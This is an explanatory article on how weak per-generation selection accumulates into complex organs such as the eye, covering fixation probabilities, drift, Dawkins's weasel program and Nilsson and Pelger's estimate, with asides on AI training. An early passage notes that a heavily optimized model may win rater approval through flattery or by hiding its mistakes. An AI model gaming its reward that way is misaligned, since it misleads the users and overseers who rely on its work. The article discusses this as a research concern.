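# Cumulative selection in evolution: how weak selection per generation builds complex organs, and what this implies for limits on AI training

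## Fitness, selection and chance from one generation to the next

In natural selection, inherited variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common over generations. Selection within a single generation is usually weak. One variant might leave 1% or 0.1% more offspring than another, and chance has far more effect on which individuals survive. Yet natural selection has produced eyes and immune systems. Some biologists hold that small advantages accumulate without any fixed limit. Others think that weak selection limits what evolution can build, or that large steps and ready-made parts explain much of how complex organs evolved.

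The question matters for AI because training also consists of many small rounds of scoring and adjustment. The score is nearly always a measurable proxy for what the developers want, such as the approval of human raters in place of actual helpfulness. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Approval and helpfulness rise together under light optimization pressure, but under heavy pressure a model may come to win approval by flattery or by hiding its mistakes, without becoming more helpful. Some people therefore hope to keep the optimization mild by keeping every step small, but this helps only if the small steps add up to little optimization in total.

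### Fitness and the selection coefficient

A type's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues call this absolute fitness in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, and distinguish it from relative fitness, which compares a type with the rest of its population. Most of population genetics uses relative fitness, because the proportions of different types depend only on their fitness relative to each other.

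The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage of one variant over another per generation. With s = 0.01, carriers of the favoured variant leave 101 surviving offspring for every 100 left by the same number of non-carriers. The British geneticist Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, defined nearly the same quantity by counting survivors. With his coefficient at 0.01, two types that start in equal numbers survive to breed in the ratio 100 to 99.

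Relative fitness doesn't measure how well the population is doing, so a variant can become more common in every generation while the population declines. Haldane pointed out that if selection only helps organisms compete with members of their own species for food or mates, the population will tend to shrink and may even disappear.

### How long a favoured variant takes to spread

The arithmetic is simplest in a haploid organism, one with a single copy of each gene, such as a bacterium. If a fraction p of the population carries the favoured variant, the odds of the variant are p/(1 − p), the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. In each generation the carriers multiply by a factor of 1 + s relative to the non-carriers, so after t generations the odds have grown by a factor of (1 + s)^t. At s = 0.01, the odds double about every 70 generations.

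A new variant begins as one copy in a population of N, at odds of about 1/N. It has practically taken over when all but one individual carries it, at odds of about N. The odds must therefore grow by a factor of N². Setting (1 + s)^t equal to N² and taking logarithms gives t = 2 ln(N)/ln(1 + s), and because ln(1 + s) is very close to s when s is small,

t ≈ 2 ln(N)/s.

Stephan (2025) uses this expression in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* and obtains a fixation time of 198 generations for a population of 20,000 and a very large advantage of 10% (s = 0.1). For N = 10,000, fixation takes about 1,840 generations at s = 0.01 and about 18,400 at s = 0.001, so a variant with one-tenth the advantage takes ten times as long. Population size matters much less because fixation time grows only with its logarithm. In a population of a million, a variant with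 s = 0.01 needs about 2,760 generations, 1.5 times as many as in a population of 10,000.

A favoured variant spreads fastest when the two types are equally common, because its frequency p changes by roughly s × p × (1 − p) per generation. At s = 0.01, p rises by a quarter of a percentage point per generation at that midpoint, but by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point when one copy in 10,000 is the variant. Haldane described the resulting S-shaped curve and calculated that a type with an advantage of one in a thousand needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

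Sexual organisms with two copies of each gene take longer. Haldane calculated that the same change takes 16,582 generations when the gene is completely dominant or completely recessive. A favoured recessive gene spreads especially slowly at first because it affects only individuals with two copies, and while it is rare, almost every carrier has just one.

### Drift

In a finite population, offspring numbers vary by chance around the averages used so far, so the frequency of a variant changes at random from one generation to the next even when the variant has no effect on fitness. Biologists call this genetic drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard way to represent drift, each of the N places in the new generation is filled by the offspring of a parent drawn at random from the old one, with fitter parents slightly more likely to be drawn. N is the effective population size, meaning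 the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. It is often well below the actual number of individuals, for example when a few of them do most of the breeding.

When half of a population of 10,000 carries a variant, drift typically moves its frequency by about half a percentage point per generation, in either direction. Selection for a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) moves it by a quarter of a point, so chance has the larger effect in any one generation. But selection always pushes in the same direction, while the random changes partly cancel. The effect of selection therefore grows in proportion to the number of generations, and the effect of drift grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after about four generations. After a hundred, selection has raised the variant's frequency from 50% to about 73%, and drift has typically shifted that figure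 by only four or five points.

With s = 0.00001, the same calculation gives about four million generations for the effect of selection to match that of drift. Drift carries one variant to fixation, the state in which every member of the population has it, long before then, and selection barely affects which variant that is. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, put the time that a successful neutral mutation takes to fix at about 4N generations in a population with two copies of each gene. The equivalent for a haploid population is about 2N, or 20,000 generations for a population of 10,000.

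### The chance that a new mutation takes over

A favourable mutation first appears in a single individual, and drift is most likely to eliminate it at this stage. If the carrier's number of surviving offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with a mean just above one, the carrier has about a 37% chance of leaving none. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026) gives the same figure for loss in the first generation when the selective advantage, s, is small. If the mutation survives, it faces nearly the same risk in the next generation, with only one or two copies in the population.

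In 1927 Haldane worked out the chance of surviving all of these generations. Call it y. The mutation's line dies out only if each of the carrier's offspring founds a line that dies out too, and with Poisson numbers this condition becomes

1 − y = e^(−(1+s)y).

Taking logarithms and expanding for small y gives s ≈ y/2, so y ≈ 2s. A new mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of establishing itself. Smith and colleagues give the more general form 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in offspring number, so a species loses more of its beneficial mutations when a few lucky parents produce most of the young. The rule also fails when s is large. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (2019) simulated 200,000 mutations at each value of s in a population of 250,000, and the results followed 2s closely when s was small but diverged from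 it as s grew. Haldane had already calculated that even a mutation that doubles the number of offspring is lost about 20% of the time.

Haldane's method assumes a population so large that the mutation can never run out of room. The Japanese geneticist Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula for finite populations that covers neutral and harmful mutations too. For a single new copy in a haploid population, in the form that *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) uses, the probability of fixation is

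(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

When Ns is large, the denominator is practically 1 and Haldane's 2s comes back. As s approaches zero the expression approaches 1/N. That is what it should be for a neutral mutation, since one of the N copies present today will eventually supply the whole population and each has the same chance of being the one. For N = 10,000 the formula gives these values:

| Selection coefficient s | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
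|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98% | 198 times |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 20 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.023% | 2.3 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.011% | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.010% | the same |
| −0.0001 | 0.003% | 0.3 times |

At s = 0.01, about 98% of new favourable mutations die out, but such a mutation is still 198 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. At s = 0.00001, the chance of fixation is barely above the neutral 1/N, so selection has practically no effect. The change comes around s = 1/N, here 0.0001. Harmful mutations of about that size still fix at roughly a third of the neutral rate, so some biologists treat this point, the drift barrier, as a limit on how far selection can refine anything.

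Nearly all of the risk of losing a beneficial mutation comes in the first generations, when few individuals carry it. If m individuals already carry the variant, the chance that all of their lines fail is about (1 − 2s)^m. At s = 0.01, about 35 carriers are enough to make eventual success more likely than not, and with 230 the chance of failure falls to about 1%. The same formula applies to a mutation that keeps recurring, so after 35 separate appearances it has probably taken hold at least once. The mutations that succeed are mostly those that happened to spread quickly at first, so they reach fixation sooner than a calculation that ignores chance would predict. Smith and colleagues give their average time to fixation as roughly 2(ln(sN) + 0.58)/s, which for N = 10,000 and s = 0.01 is a little over 1,000 generations instead of 1,840.

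How much the early losses matter depends on where the variation comes from. If evolution has to wait for each new mutation, the 98% loss slows it greatly. McCandlish and Stoltzfus note that Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the founders of the theory, mostly believed that selection works largely on variants already present in many copies, which are unlikely to die out early.

### Traits that depend on many genes

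Height, milk yield and running speed do not depend on one gene. For such traits, breeders and biologists follow the average of the trait instead of the frequency of a variant, using the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the trait's average among the individuals that breed minus its average in the whole population before selection. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (2018) defines the heritability h² as the share of the trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and so pass reliably to offspring. Suppose a field of plants averages 100 cm, the plants that set seed average 104 cm, and h² is 0.25. Then S is 4 cm, R is 0.25 × 4 = 1 cm, and the next generation should average 101 cm. The other 3 cm of the parents' advantage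 came from good soil, luck and gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

Selection on the trait may be quite strong here while selection on each gene is very weak, because hundreds or thousands of genes share the effect. Drift then matters for each gene, but part of the response survives. Kimura's paper includes a result that the geneticist Alan Robertson found in 1960. When selection on a gene is weak compared with drift, the expected total advance in the gene's frequency equals the change in the first generation multiplied by the number of gene copies in the population. In a haploid population of 10,000, with a variant at 50% and s = 0.00001, selection moves the frequency by 0.00025 of a percentage point in the first generation. It raises the favoured variant's chance of eventually fixing from 50% to 52.5%. This gain of 2.5 percentage points is ten thousand times the first step, though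 chance still largely decides which variant fixes.

### Single-step selection, cumulative selection and bits

Single-step selection chooses once among independent random candidates and carries nothing over to a next round. Cumulative selection starts each round from the survivors of the last and varies them again, which makes it far more powerful. For example, a panel might have 20 switches, each with one correct position, and a score that counts how many are correct. A person who resets every switch at random after each failure will need about a million attempts on average, since there are 2^20 possible settings. A person who starts with ten switches wrong, flips one at random and keeps the flip only when the score rises will finish after about 59 flips on average. The second method works because the score rises with each correct switch. If the score registered only a fully correct panel,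 the second person would keep no partial improvements.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a correct panel represents 20 bits. A position in DNA has four possible letters and can hold two bits. The same unit can measure what selection has done to a population, although selection usually makes an outcome more likely without making it certain. To handle such cases, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

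D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)).

The sum runs over all possible outcomes u. Here φ(u) is the probability of an outcome under mutation and drift alone, and ψ(u) is its probability with selection added. If selection makes no difference, D is zero. If selection determines the letters at n positions in the DNA and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. For a gene with two variants that would otherwise be equally likely to prevail, D is about half a bit if selection raises one variant's chance to 90%, and one bit if it makes the outcome certain. In Robertson's case, where the chance rises to 52.5%, D is about 0.0018 bits. Machine learning researchers often use natural logarithms in the same formula and give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

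### The training loop

An AI language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the probability of each possible output for a given input. These probabilities make up the model's policy. In the kind of training that raises worries about proxies, the model produces a batch of outputs and a scoring procedure rates them. The scorer may be a program that checks answers or a second model that predicts human approval. An algorithm then makes a small change to all of the weights so that high-scoring outputs become somewhat more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The changed model produces the next batch, often for thousands of rounds. The process is cumulative because each round begins where the last one ended. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and commonly measure the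 distance by KL divergence.

### Step, pace and final level

People who call selection or training "weak" may mean that a single step has little effect, that progress is slow, or that the level finally reached is low. A process can be weak in one of these ways and strong in another.

The selection coefficient s measures the strength of selection on a single gene in one generation, and the selection differential S measures it for a trait. The nearest counterpart in AI training is the size of one update to the weights.

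The pace of evolution, meaning how much changes per generation, depends on more than the force of selection. A variant with s = 0.01 increases in frequency 2,500 times faster when its frequency is 50% than when it is 1 in 10,000. Even severe selection on a trait produces almost no response if the trait's heritability is near zero. Pace also depends on the supply of new mutations. McCandlish and Stoltzfus describe models in which the rate of evolution is the number of new mutations per generation multiplied by the chance that each one fixes. If one favourable mutation with s = 0.01 appears every generation, and the genes involved evolve independently, then a mutation that will eventually fix appears about once every 50 generations. A population ten times larger, with the same mutation rate per individual, produces ten times as many of these successful mutations at the same s.

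The final level is how far the population has moved by the time the process stops or settles into balance. A variant with s = 0.001 takes longer to spread than one with s = 0.01 and is lost more often, but either one ends at 100% of the population if it gets through the first generations. Hledík and colleagues treat the rate at which information accumulates separately from the amount that selection can maintain against mutation and drift. They also point out that in animal and plant breeding, and in computer programs that imitate evolution, selection beyond a certain strength can increase the immediate response but lower the final level, because it uses up the genetic diversity that later rounds depend on.

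The usual ways of keeping AI training mild also act on different quantities. Smaller updates reduce how much the model changes at each step, but they don't limit the number of steps. Stopping early limits the number of steps. A penalty on KL divergence discourages the model from moving far from the reference policy, however many steps it takes.

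## The view that small advantages can build an eye

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin treated the eye as a hard case for his own theory, placing it among "organs of extreme perfection and complication". He admitted that it seemed absurd to suppose that natural selection had formed an instrument that adjusts its own focus, controls how much light enters and corrects for optical errors. But he argued that natural selection could have formed the eye, however hard that is to imagine, if certain conditions held. A series of gradations had to connect a simple, imperfect eye to a complex one, with each useful to the animal that had it. Eyes also had to vary slightly, and offspring had to inherit the variations. The book's closing chapter attributes complex organs to "innumerable slight variations, each good for the individual possessor". Darwin also wrote that his theory would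 fail if someone showed that a complex organ existed that could not possibly have formed through many small, successive modifications.

The intermediate eyes are mostly gone. An article in *Evolution: Education and Outreach*'s special issue on eyes quotes Darwin's explanation that improved forms generally exterminate the forms they came from. Darwin therefore asked whether simpler eyes work at all. Among living molluscs, limpets have open cups, the nautilus has a pinhole eye with no lens, and the octopus has a lens eye much like a human one. None of these animals descends from another, so they don't trace the path evolution took, but they show that an animal can live with an eye at each of these stages.

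### Fisher's case for small steps

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a mathematical reason to expect small steps in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He pictured an organism as a point in space and the best possible design for its surroundings as another point. Each dimension of the space stands for one feature. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it is an improvement only if the organism ends up closer to the best design. In three dimensions the chance of an improvement is

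½ × (1 − r/d),

where d is twice the present distance from the best design. A minute change has almost a 50% chance of helping, and a change larger than d can't help at all.

Real organs have many more than three features to get right, which makes large changes much riskier. Fisher found that with n features, the chance that a mutation is an improvement depends on how its size r compares with a standard size of d/√n. The chance is about 46% at one-tenth of the standard size, about 16% at the standard size, and about 0.1% at three times the standard size. He compared this to a microscope that is nearly in focus. A large random shift of its lenses will almost certainly blur the image, but a shift much smaller than any the operator would make on purpose is about as likely to sharpen it as to blur it.

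Fisher's geometric model gives the share of mutations that are improvements, but not how many of those survive. A new beneficial mutation becomes established with a probability of about 2s, where s is its selective advantage, so the smallest improvements are lost to chance most often. Biologists who favour larger steps later used this omission to argue their case.

Fisher also answered people who said that natural selection needs a long run of luck. Each bet in a casino is decided by chance, but the owner's income is dependable because his small edge applies to every bet. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" gives the rate at which selection's gains add up: a population's average fitness rises in each generation by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness. If inherited differences give fitness a standard deviation of 10%, the variance is 0.01 and average fitness rises by 1% per generation.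 Fisher thought that changes in climate and improvements in competitors cancel most of the gain, so he didn't expect fitness to climb forever. But the theorem sets no final level, and selection can continue as long as mutation keeps supplying differences in fitness. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* connects Fisher's preference for small mutations to Darwin's gradualism and to the popular books of the British biologist Richard Dawkins.

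### Dawkins's phrase program

Dawkins made the best-known case for this view in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He thought that people who find the evolution of complex organs hard to believe usually have single-step selection in mind, and he wrote a small computer program to show how much difference accumulation makes. The program had to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Dawkins estimated that a computer typing whole strings at random would need about 10^30 years to produce the right one.

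The cumulative version also began with a random string. The program copied it many times with occasional random errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, and repeated the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the full line after 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour on a slow version of the program, and a faster version took 11 seconds.

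The exact number of generations means little, because it depends on how many copies the program makes and how often it miscopies. The High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* describes a similar program with a shorter line of 23 characters, only ten copies per round and a 1% chance of replacing each letter. That program took 1,240 rounds, many times more than Dawkins's runs, but a random search would have to try about 10^33 strings.

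John Durant, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, saw nothing new in the basic argument but praised Dawkins's presentation of it. He also called cumulative selection the only even halfway plausible theory of organic complexity anyone had proposed.

### How search time grows with complexity

Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, turned the phrase example into a general model in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026). He calculates how long different kinds of search take to match a sequence of L characters from an alphabet of b symbols. His version doesn't need a population. It works like a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, where someone spins the wheels at random once a second and leaves alone any wheel that shows the right letter.

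Let p be the chance that a given wrong character becomes correct in one round. For the lock, p is 1/26. If the characters must become correct in a fixed order, each takes 1/p rounds on average, so all L take about L/p rounds. If they can become correct in any order, progress is quick at first because many characters could be the next to match. With d characters still wrong, the next match takes about 1/(dp) rounds. Adding these times from d = L down to d = 1 gives a total of approximately (ln L + 0.58)/p rounds.

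| Type of search | Expected number of rounds | 23 letters at one round per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random, starting afresh each time | b^L | about 10^25 years |
| Cumulative, in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | about ten minutes |
| Cumulative, in any order | about (ln L + 0.58)/p | about a minute and a half |

The second row includes a small correction for rounds in which more than one letter comes right. Adding a letter to the sequence multiplies the random search time by 26 but adds only about 25 seconds to the search in a fixed order.

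A large population doesn't make random search practical for long sequences. With N independent searchers the expected time is b^L/N, so the length of sequence they can find in a given time grows only with the logarithm of N. Arthur calculates that a billion random trials will typically find a six-letter sequence, and that a billion individuals making a billion trials each will find a twelve-letter one. He uses this to reject explanations that rely on a complex adaptation arising by luck among very many attempts.

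The fixed-order search is harder because only one route works. Arthur illustrates it with a word game in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. Four changes would be enough if any string were allowed, but the real-word rule raises the number to five, as in HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Arthur notes that under such a rule a path might be extremely long or might not exist. The biological counterpart of a real word is an organism that can survive and reproduce. Real cases should fall between the two searches, since several routes to an adaptation may be viable but not every route will be.

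His definition of cumulative selection follows from these search times. It is a random search that finds a complex adaptation by accumulating small changes, in a time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of changes. He gives three conditions for it:

1. The features of some entity vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the entity last longer than others.
3. Variation is not so fast that it destroys gains before anything can build on them (the limit is the error threshold).

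In a population under natural selection, variation between individuals meets the first condition, differences in survival and reproduction meet the second, and inheritance meets the third. But the conditions don't require reproduction, and Arthur also applies them to single entities, including a grove of aspen that grows from one root system and a neural network in training. Variation that doesn't affect survival fails the second condition, and a random search fails the third because it discards every partial match.

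Arthur also separates cumulative selection from repeated filtering. If someone pours beads through a stack of ever finer meshes, only the smallest reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have given the same result. Dawkins made a similar point about waves that sort the pebbles on a beach by size. Filtering can only return what was already in the stock. In a stock of a billion random 23-letter strings, the best one will typically have about ten letters right, and further filtering can't improve it. The phrase program gets further because it makes new variants of the best string it has found so far.

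### The objection that the phrase is a fixed target

The phrase program compares every string with a target phrase that Dawkins typed in beforehand, but evolution has no such target. The philosopher Dallas Willard raises this objection in *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* and acknowledges that Dawkins, who called his own example misleading on this point, raised it first. Dawkins wrote that "life isn't like that" because natural selection responds only to survival and reproduction in the present, never to a distant goal.

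Dawkins answered with a second program that had no target. It drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from the values of nine "genes". Each offspring differed from its parent by one unit in one gene, and Dawkins chose which offspring would breed. Starting from a dot, he bred figures resembling insects within 29 generations, although he had expected only tree shapes. This shows that small steps can produce forms nobody planned. The process is still artificial selection, as Durant points out in a review, and Dawkins began to favour insect-like figures once he noticed them.

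Arthur has a different answer. He is asking how long a random process would take to reach something complex that already exists, such as an eye, and for that question it makes sense to fix the end point in advance. This seems right, but there is also a more direct answer to the objection. The program uses the target phrase only to calculate a score, so the runs would go exactly the same way if nobody had written the phrase down and each correct letter simply made a string more likely to survive.

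The scoring is a much bigger assumption. As with the panel of 20 switches, every correct letter adds a point, so some small change always helps. Dawkins knew that critics denied this of real organs, and he discussed a passage by C. E. Raven on cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and whose chicks throw out the host's own young. Raven held that each of these habits is useless without the others, so all must have appeared at once. Dawkins replied that a rudimentary version of such a system is usually better than nothing. An animal with half an eye may notice which way a predator is moving, even if it doesn't see a clear image.

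If Raven were right about even part of the path, the search would take far longer. In Arthur's lock, one letter takes 26 seconds on average. If five letters counted only when all of them were right together, they would take 26^5 seconds, or about four and a half months, while the other 18 letters would take less than eight minutes even if they had to be found one at a time in a fixed order. The argument for cumulative selection therefore needs a path on which each step is an improvement small enough for ordinary variation to supply. No general theorem guarantees such a path for every organ. For the eye, researchers can look for one, because the laws of optics determine how well a given shape can form an image.

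### Nilsson and Pelger's calculation

In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), the Swedish biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger look for this path and estimate how long evolution would take to follow it. They begin with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They assume that selection always favours an eye that can detect more spatial detail.

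A flat patch detects how bright the surroundings are but gives almost no information about where the light comes from. If the patch sinks slightly in the middle, its rim shades some cells from light on one side, so different cells receive light from different directions. Each further increase in depth narrows the range of directions a cell responds to. The patch becomes a hemispherical cup after 538 steps. Once the cup is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing its opening sharpens the image more than deepening it does.

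A narrower opening also lets in less light, so the image eventually becomes too dim for further narrowing to help. From then on, a lens helps. It starts as a region of slightly denser protein in the transparent filling. This region bends light a little more strongly, and even a weak lens concentrates some of the light. The lens gradually becomes spherical, grows denser at its centre and moves into position, until it focuses a sharp image on the light-sensitive layer.

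Nilsson and Pelger divided the transformation into 1,829 steps, each a 1% change in a length, a width or a protein density. Multiplied together, these changes make a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million, enough to stretch a 10 cm finger to 8,000 km. No single part of the eye changes nearly that much, because the factor combines the changes in all the parts. It also treats them as happening one after another, whereas in a real population several parts could change at the same time.

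To turn steps into generations, they used a form of the breeder's equation:

R = h² × i × V × m.

Here m is the average of the feature that is changing and h² is its heritability, which they set at 0.5. V is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average, and they set it at 0.01, so that a typical animal differs from the average by about 1%. The selection intensity i is the selection differential divided by the standard deviation, and they set this at 0.01 too. In practice this means that an animal one standard deviation better than average leaves about 1% more offspring. The response is then

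R = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × m = 0.00005m,

a change of 0.005% per generation. The number of generations t has to satisfy 1.00005^t = 1.01^1829. Taking logarithms gives t = 1829 × ln(1.01)/ln(1.00005), or about 364,000. Each 1% step takes about 199 generations. For small aquatic animals that breed once a year, the entire process would take a few hundred thousand years.

A heritability of 0.5 is ordinary for a body measurement, so the estimate is pessimistic mainly because of the other two values. They are low enough that drift might matter. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, drift typically moves the average of a trait like this only about a tenth as far as selection does over the 199 generations of one step. In a population of 100, drift and selection would move it roughly equally far, and the eye would improve much less steadily.

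### Criticisms of the estimate

The biologist T. Ryan Gregory points out in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* (2008) that this work is a theoretical model, although popular accounts sometimes describe it as a computer simulation of eye evolution. Nilsson and Pelger chose a sequence of shapes, used optics to check that each was better than the one before, and calculated how long the sequence would take at a given rate. They did not simulate a population of animals finding the route by trial and error. Gregory adds that lens eyes need not have evolved along this straight line. He thinks the model still establishes that very small changes can improve an image at every step, and that the time required is short by evolutionary standards.

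The model also leaves out most of what makes an eye useful. It starts with working light-sensitive cells and doesn't include the nerves that carry their signals, the brain that interprets them or the embryonic development that builds the eye. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, by Chang, Abalusi and colleagues, describes a tool that lets users change the model's assumptions and compare the results with the fossil record. Its preliminary analyses supported the original estimate, but it lists the model's restriction to the geometry of an isolated eye as a limitation. Because R is a product, halving the heritability doubles the time to about 728,000 generations, and selection ten times weaker makes it 3.6 million. It is harder to vary the assumption that mutation keeps replacing the variation that selection uses up, for every part of the eye, over hundreds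 of thousands of generations.

Rhodes (2007), a physics student at Indiana University, challenged the claim that the estimate is an upper limit. In his bachelor's thesis, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, he estimated the time again using genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate mutation and selection. He argued that a calculation along a predetermined route ignores local optima, which are designs that every small change makes worse, even though better designs exist further away. A population may spend a long time on paths that lead to them. Rhodes concluded that the original approach underestimates the time by at least a factor of five, and probably more.

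Five times 364,000 is about 1.8 million generations. That undermines the word "pessimistic" in the original title but hardly changes the conclusion, since animals have had several hundred million years. Even a factor of 100 would give only 36 million generations. Local optima would be a more serious problem if they stopped the process altogether, because more time doesn't help a population that has no improvement within reach.

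In *Eye evolution and its functional basis* (2013), Nilsson later estimated a much longer history, with about 170 million years between the first opsins, the light-sensitive proteins that animals use to see, and eyes with high resolution. He argued that the evolution of behaviour drives the evolution of eyes. An animal that uses light only to tell day from night does not need to know where the light comes from. Once it steers towards or away from light, it benefits from pigment that shades its light-sensitive cells on one side, and once it avoids obstacles, it benefits from a coarse image. A sharp image is useful only for tasks such as hunting or recognising other animals. Each successive task also requires more light.

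The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 1994 calculation starts from a patch that already works and assumes that selection favours more detail in every generation. In the 2013 account, selection favours more detail only once an animal has the muscles, nerves and way of life to use it. Most of the 170 million years may therefore have gone into changes other than reshaping the eye. If so, weak selection per generation was not what slowed the eye's evolution for most of that time.

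### Variation in living animals and simulated ones

The calculation also assumes that animals of the same species differ slightly in their eyes, that they inherit these differences, and that the differences affect reproduction. The University of South Carolina's *Microevolutionary evidence* (2015) describes a study of *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean, in which Jeff Dudycha and colleagues asked whether tiny steps connect the large differences between the eyes of different species. According to the public broadcasters WFIU and WTIU, the researchers counted the eggs that females were carrying and found that those with bigger eyes tended to have more. They also raised genetically identical clones in the laboratory and found that genes were the main influence on eye size. The study therefore supports the assumption that animals inherit differences in their eyes. It is weaker evidence that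 better sight led to more eggs, because it found only a correlation between eye size and egg number.

Researchers have since written the kind of simulation that people mistook the 1994 paper for. In *Eye Evolution Simulation with a Genetic Algorithm*, Salas Machado, Castellanos and Lahoz-Beltra adopted the idea of considering only optical geometry, and their simulated light-sensitive sheet gradually bent into a simple dark chamber with an opening. *Evolution of Biological Eye in Computer Simulation* (2019) also starts with a flat sheet and ends with a concave pinhole eye without a lens. It scores each eye by how well a program can classify what the eye sees.

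Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Nilsson, ran the most ambitious simulation. In *What if Eye...?*, they evolved virtual animals that began with a single light sensor and had to learn to use their eyes. In every generation the researchers gave the animals new neural networks, trained them on a task and scored them on it, and the scores determined which eye designs the next generation would resemble. After about 50 generations, animals that had to get through a maze had eight to ten small eyes spread around the body, like an insect's compound eye. Animals that had to tell food from similar-looking poison had two forward-facing eyes, each with a 15-by-15 grid of sensors. The score depended only on success at the task, not on the kind of eye.

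In a second experiment, only the size of the pupil could evolve at first. The eyes went from wide open to cup-like to pinhole, and the animals stopped improving when the pupil was about 30% of its maximum size. A smaller pupil would have given a sharper image but let in too little light. From generation 30, the material in front of the pupil could also change shape and bend light. Over the next 20 generations it developed rough convex surfaces, and later it became a focused lens with a large pupil behind it. Improvement resumed once this second feature could evolve, and the best fitness score rose from 15 to 25.

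The start of the lens phase supports the gradualist view less well. Image quality fell at first, because the random shapes introduced were worse than a plain pinhole. In nature, selection would tend to eliminate animals with blurrier eyes. Nilsson and Pelger's path avoids this drop because their lens begins as a barely noticeable change in density that already helps a little. The simulation therefore confirms that a lens is worth having and that selection can refine a poor one, but their 1994 optical analysis is better evidence that the first step towards a lens can be an improvement. The simulation also doesn't test weak selection. It used only 16 animals per generation and a search method that adapts to favour the kinds of mutation that have already helped, so progress was far faster than 0.005% per generation.

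The model by Tiwary and colleagues does address part of the complaint about missing nerves. Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved, says in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved* that older models treated vision in isolation and that this one is closer to how biology works. Tiwary and colleagues found that a larger neural network reduced errors only up to a point set by the sharpness of the eye, after which the eye had to improve before more processing would help. Beyond a certain sharpness, better eyes also brought little benefit to an animal with a small network. Good vision therefore evolves through alternating improvements to the eye and the brain, and we can't work out how long the brain takes from a calculation about the eye alone.

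### What vertebrate eyes actually did

Recent work on fossils and living animals suggests that the route to the human eye was much less direct than the one Nilsson and Pelger chose. *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a hypothesis from researchers at the University of Sussex and Lund University, with Nilsson as senior author. They propose that a distant ancestor of vertebrates lost its original pair of eyes but kept a single light-sensitive organ in the middle of its head, and that this organ later evolved into two new eyes. *The Strange Origin of The Human Eye* (Öz, 2026) describes the ancestor as a small, worm-like sea creature that lived about 600 million years ago.

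According to the People's Daily (2026), in *脊椎动物的祖先竟有四只“眼睛”* ("The ancestors of vertebrates had four 'eyes'"), fossil fish from China that lived about 518 million years ago had a second pair of eyes that belonged to the pineal organ. In most living vertebrates, including humans, this organ no longer forms images but helps regulate the body's daily rhythm.

On this account, the ancestors of vertebrates lost one set of eyes, evolved another from an organ that had been doing a different job, and later lost two of the four. This history fits the gradualist argument, which requires only that each change was useful at the time. A worm that burrows or filters its food from the water may do better if it doesn't have to grow and maintain eyes. The history also leaves plenty of time for gradual change, since about 80 million years separate the proposed one-eyed ancestor from the Chinese fish, some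 45 times as long as Rhodes's minimum at one generation per year. However, selection for sharper sight started with the organ in the middle of the head, which already had light-sensitive cells and connections to the brain, rather than with a bare patch of skin.

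## The view that weak selection limits what can be built

Nilsson and Pelger calculated how quickly an eye could improve if selection constantly favoured sharper sight. Real animals also have to resist disease, find food and attract mates, and selection can improve all of these traits only through a limited number of surplus offspring. People who emphasise such limits make two claims. The first is that weak selection limits the pace of evolution, so that a species can gain only so much per generation. Hundreds of millions of years can make up for a slow pace. The second is that weak selection limits how far a species can improve, so that improvement stops at some point no matter how much time passes.

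### Haldane's cost of selection

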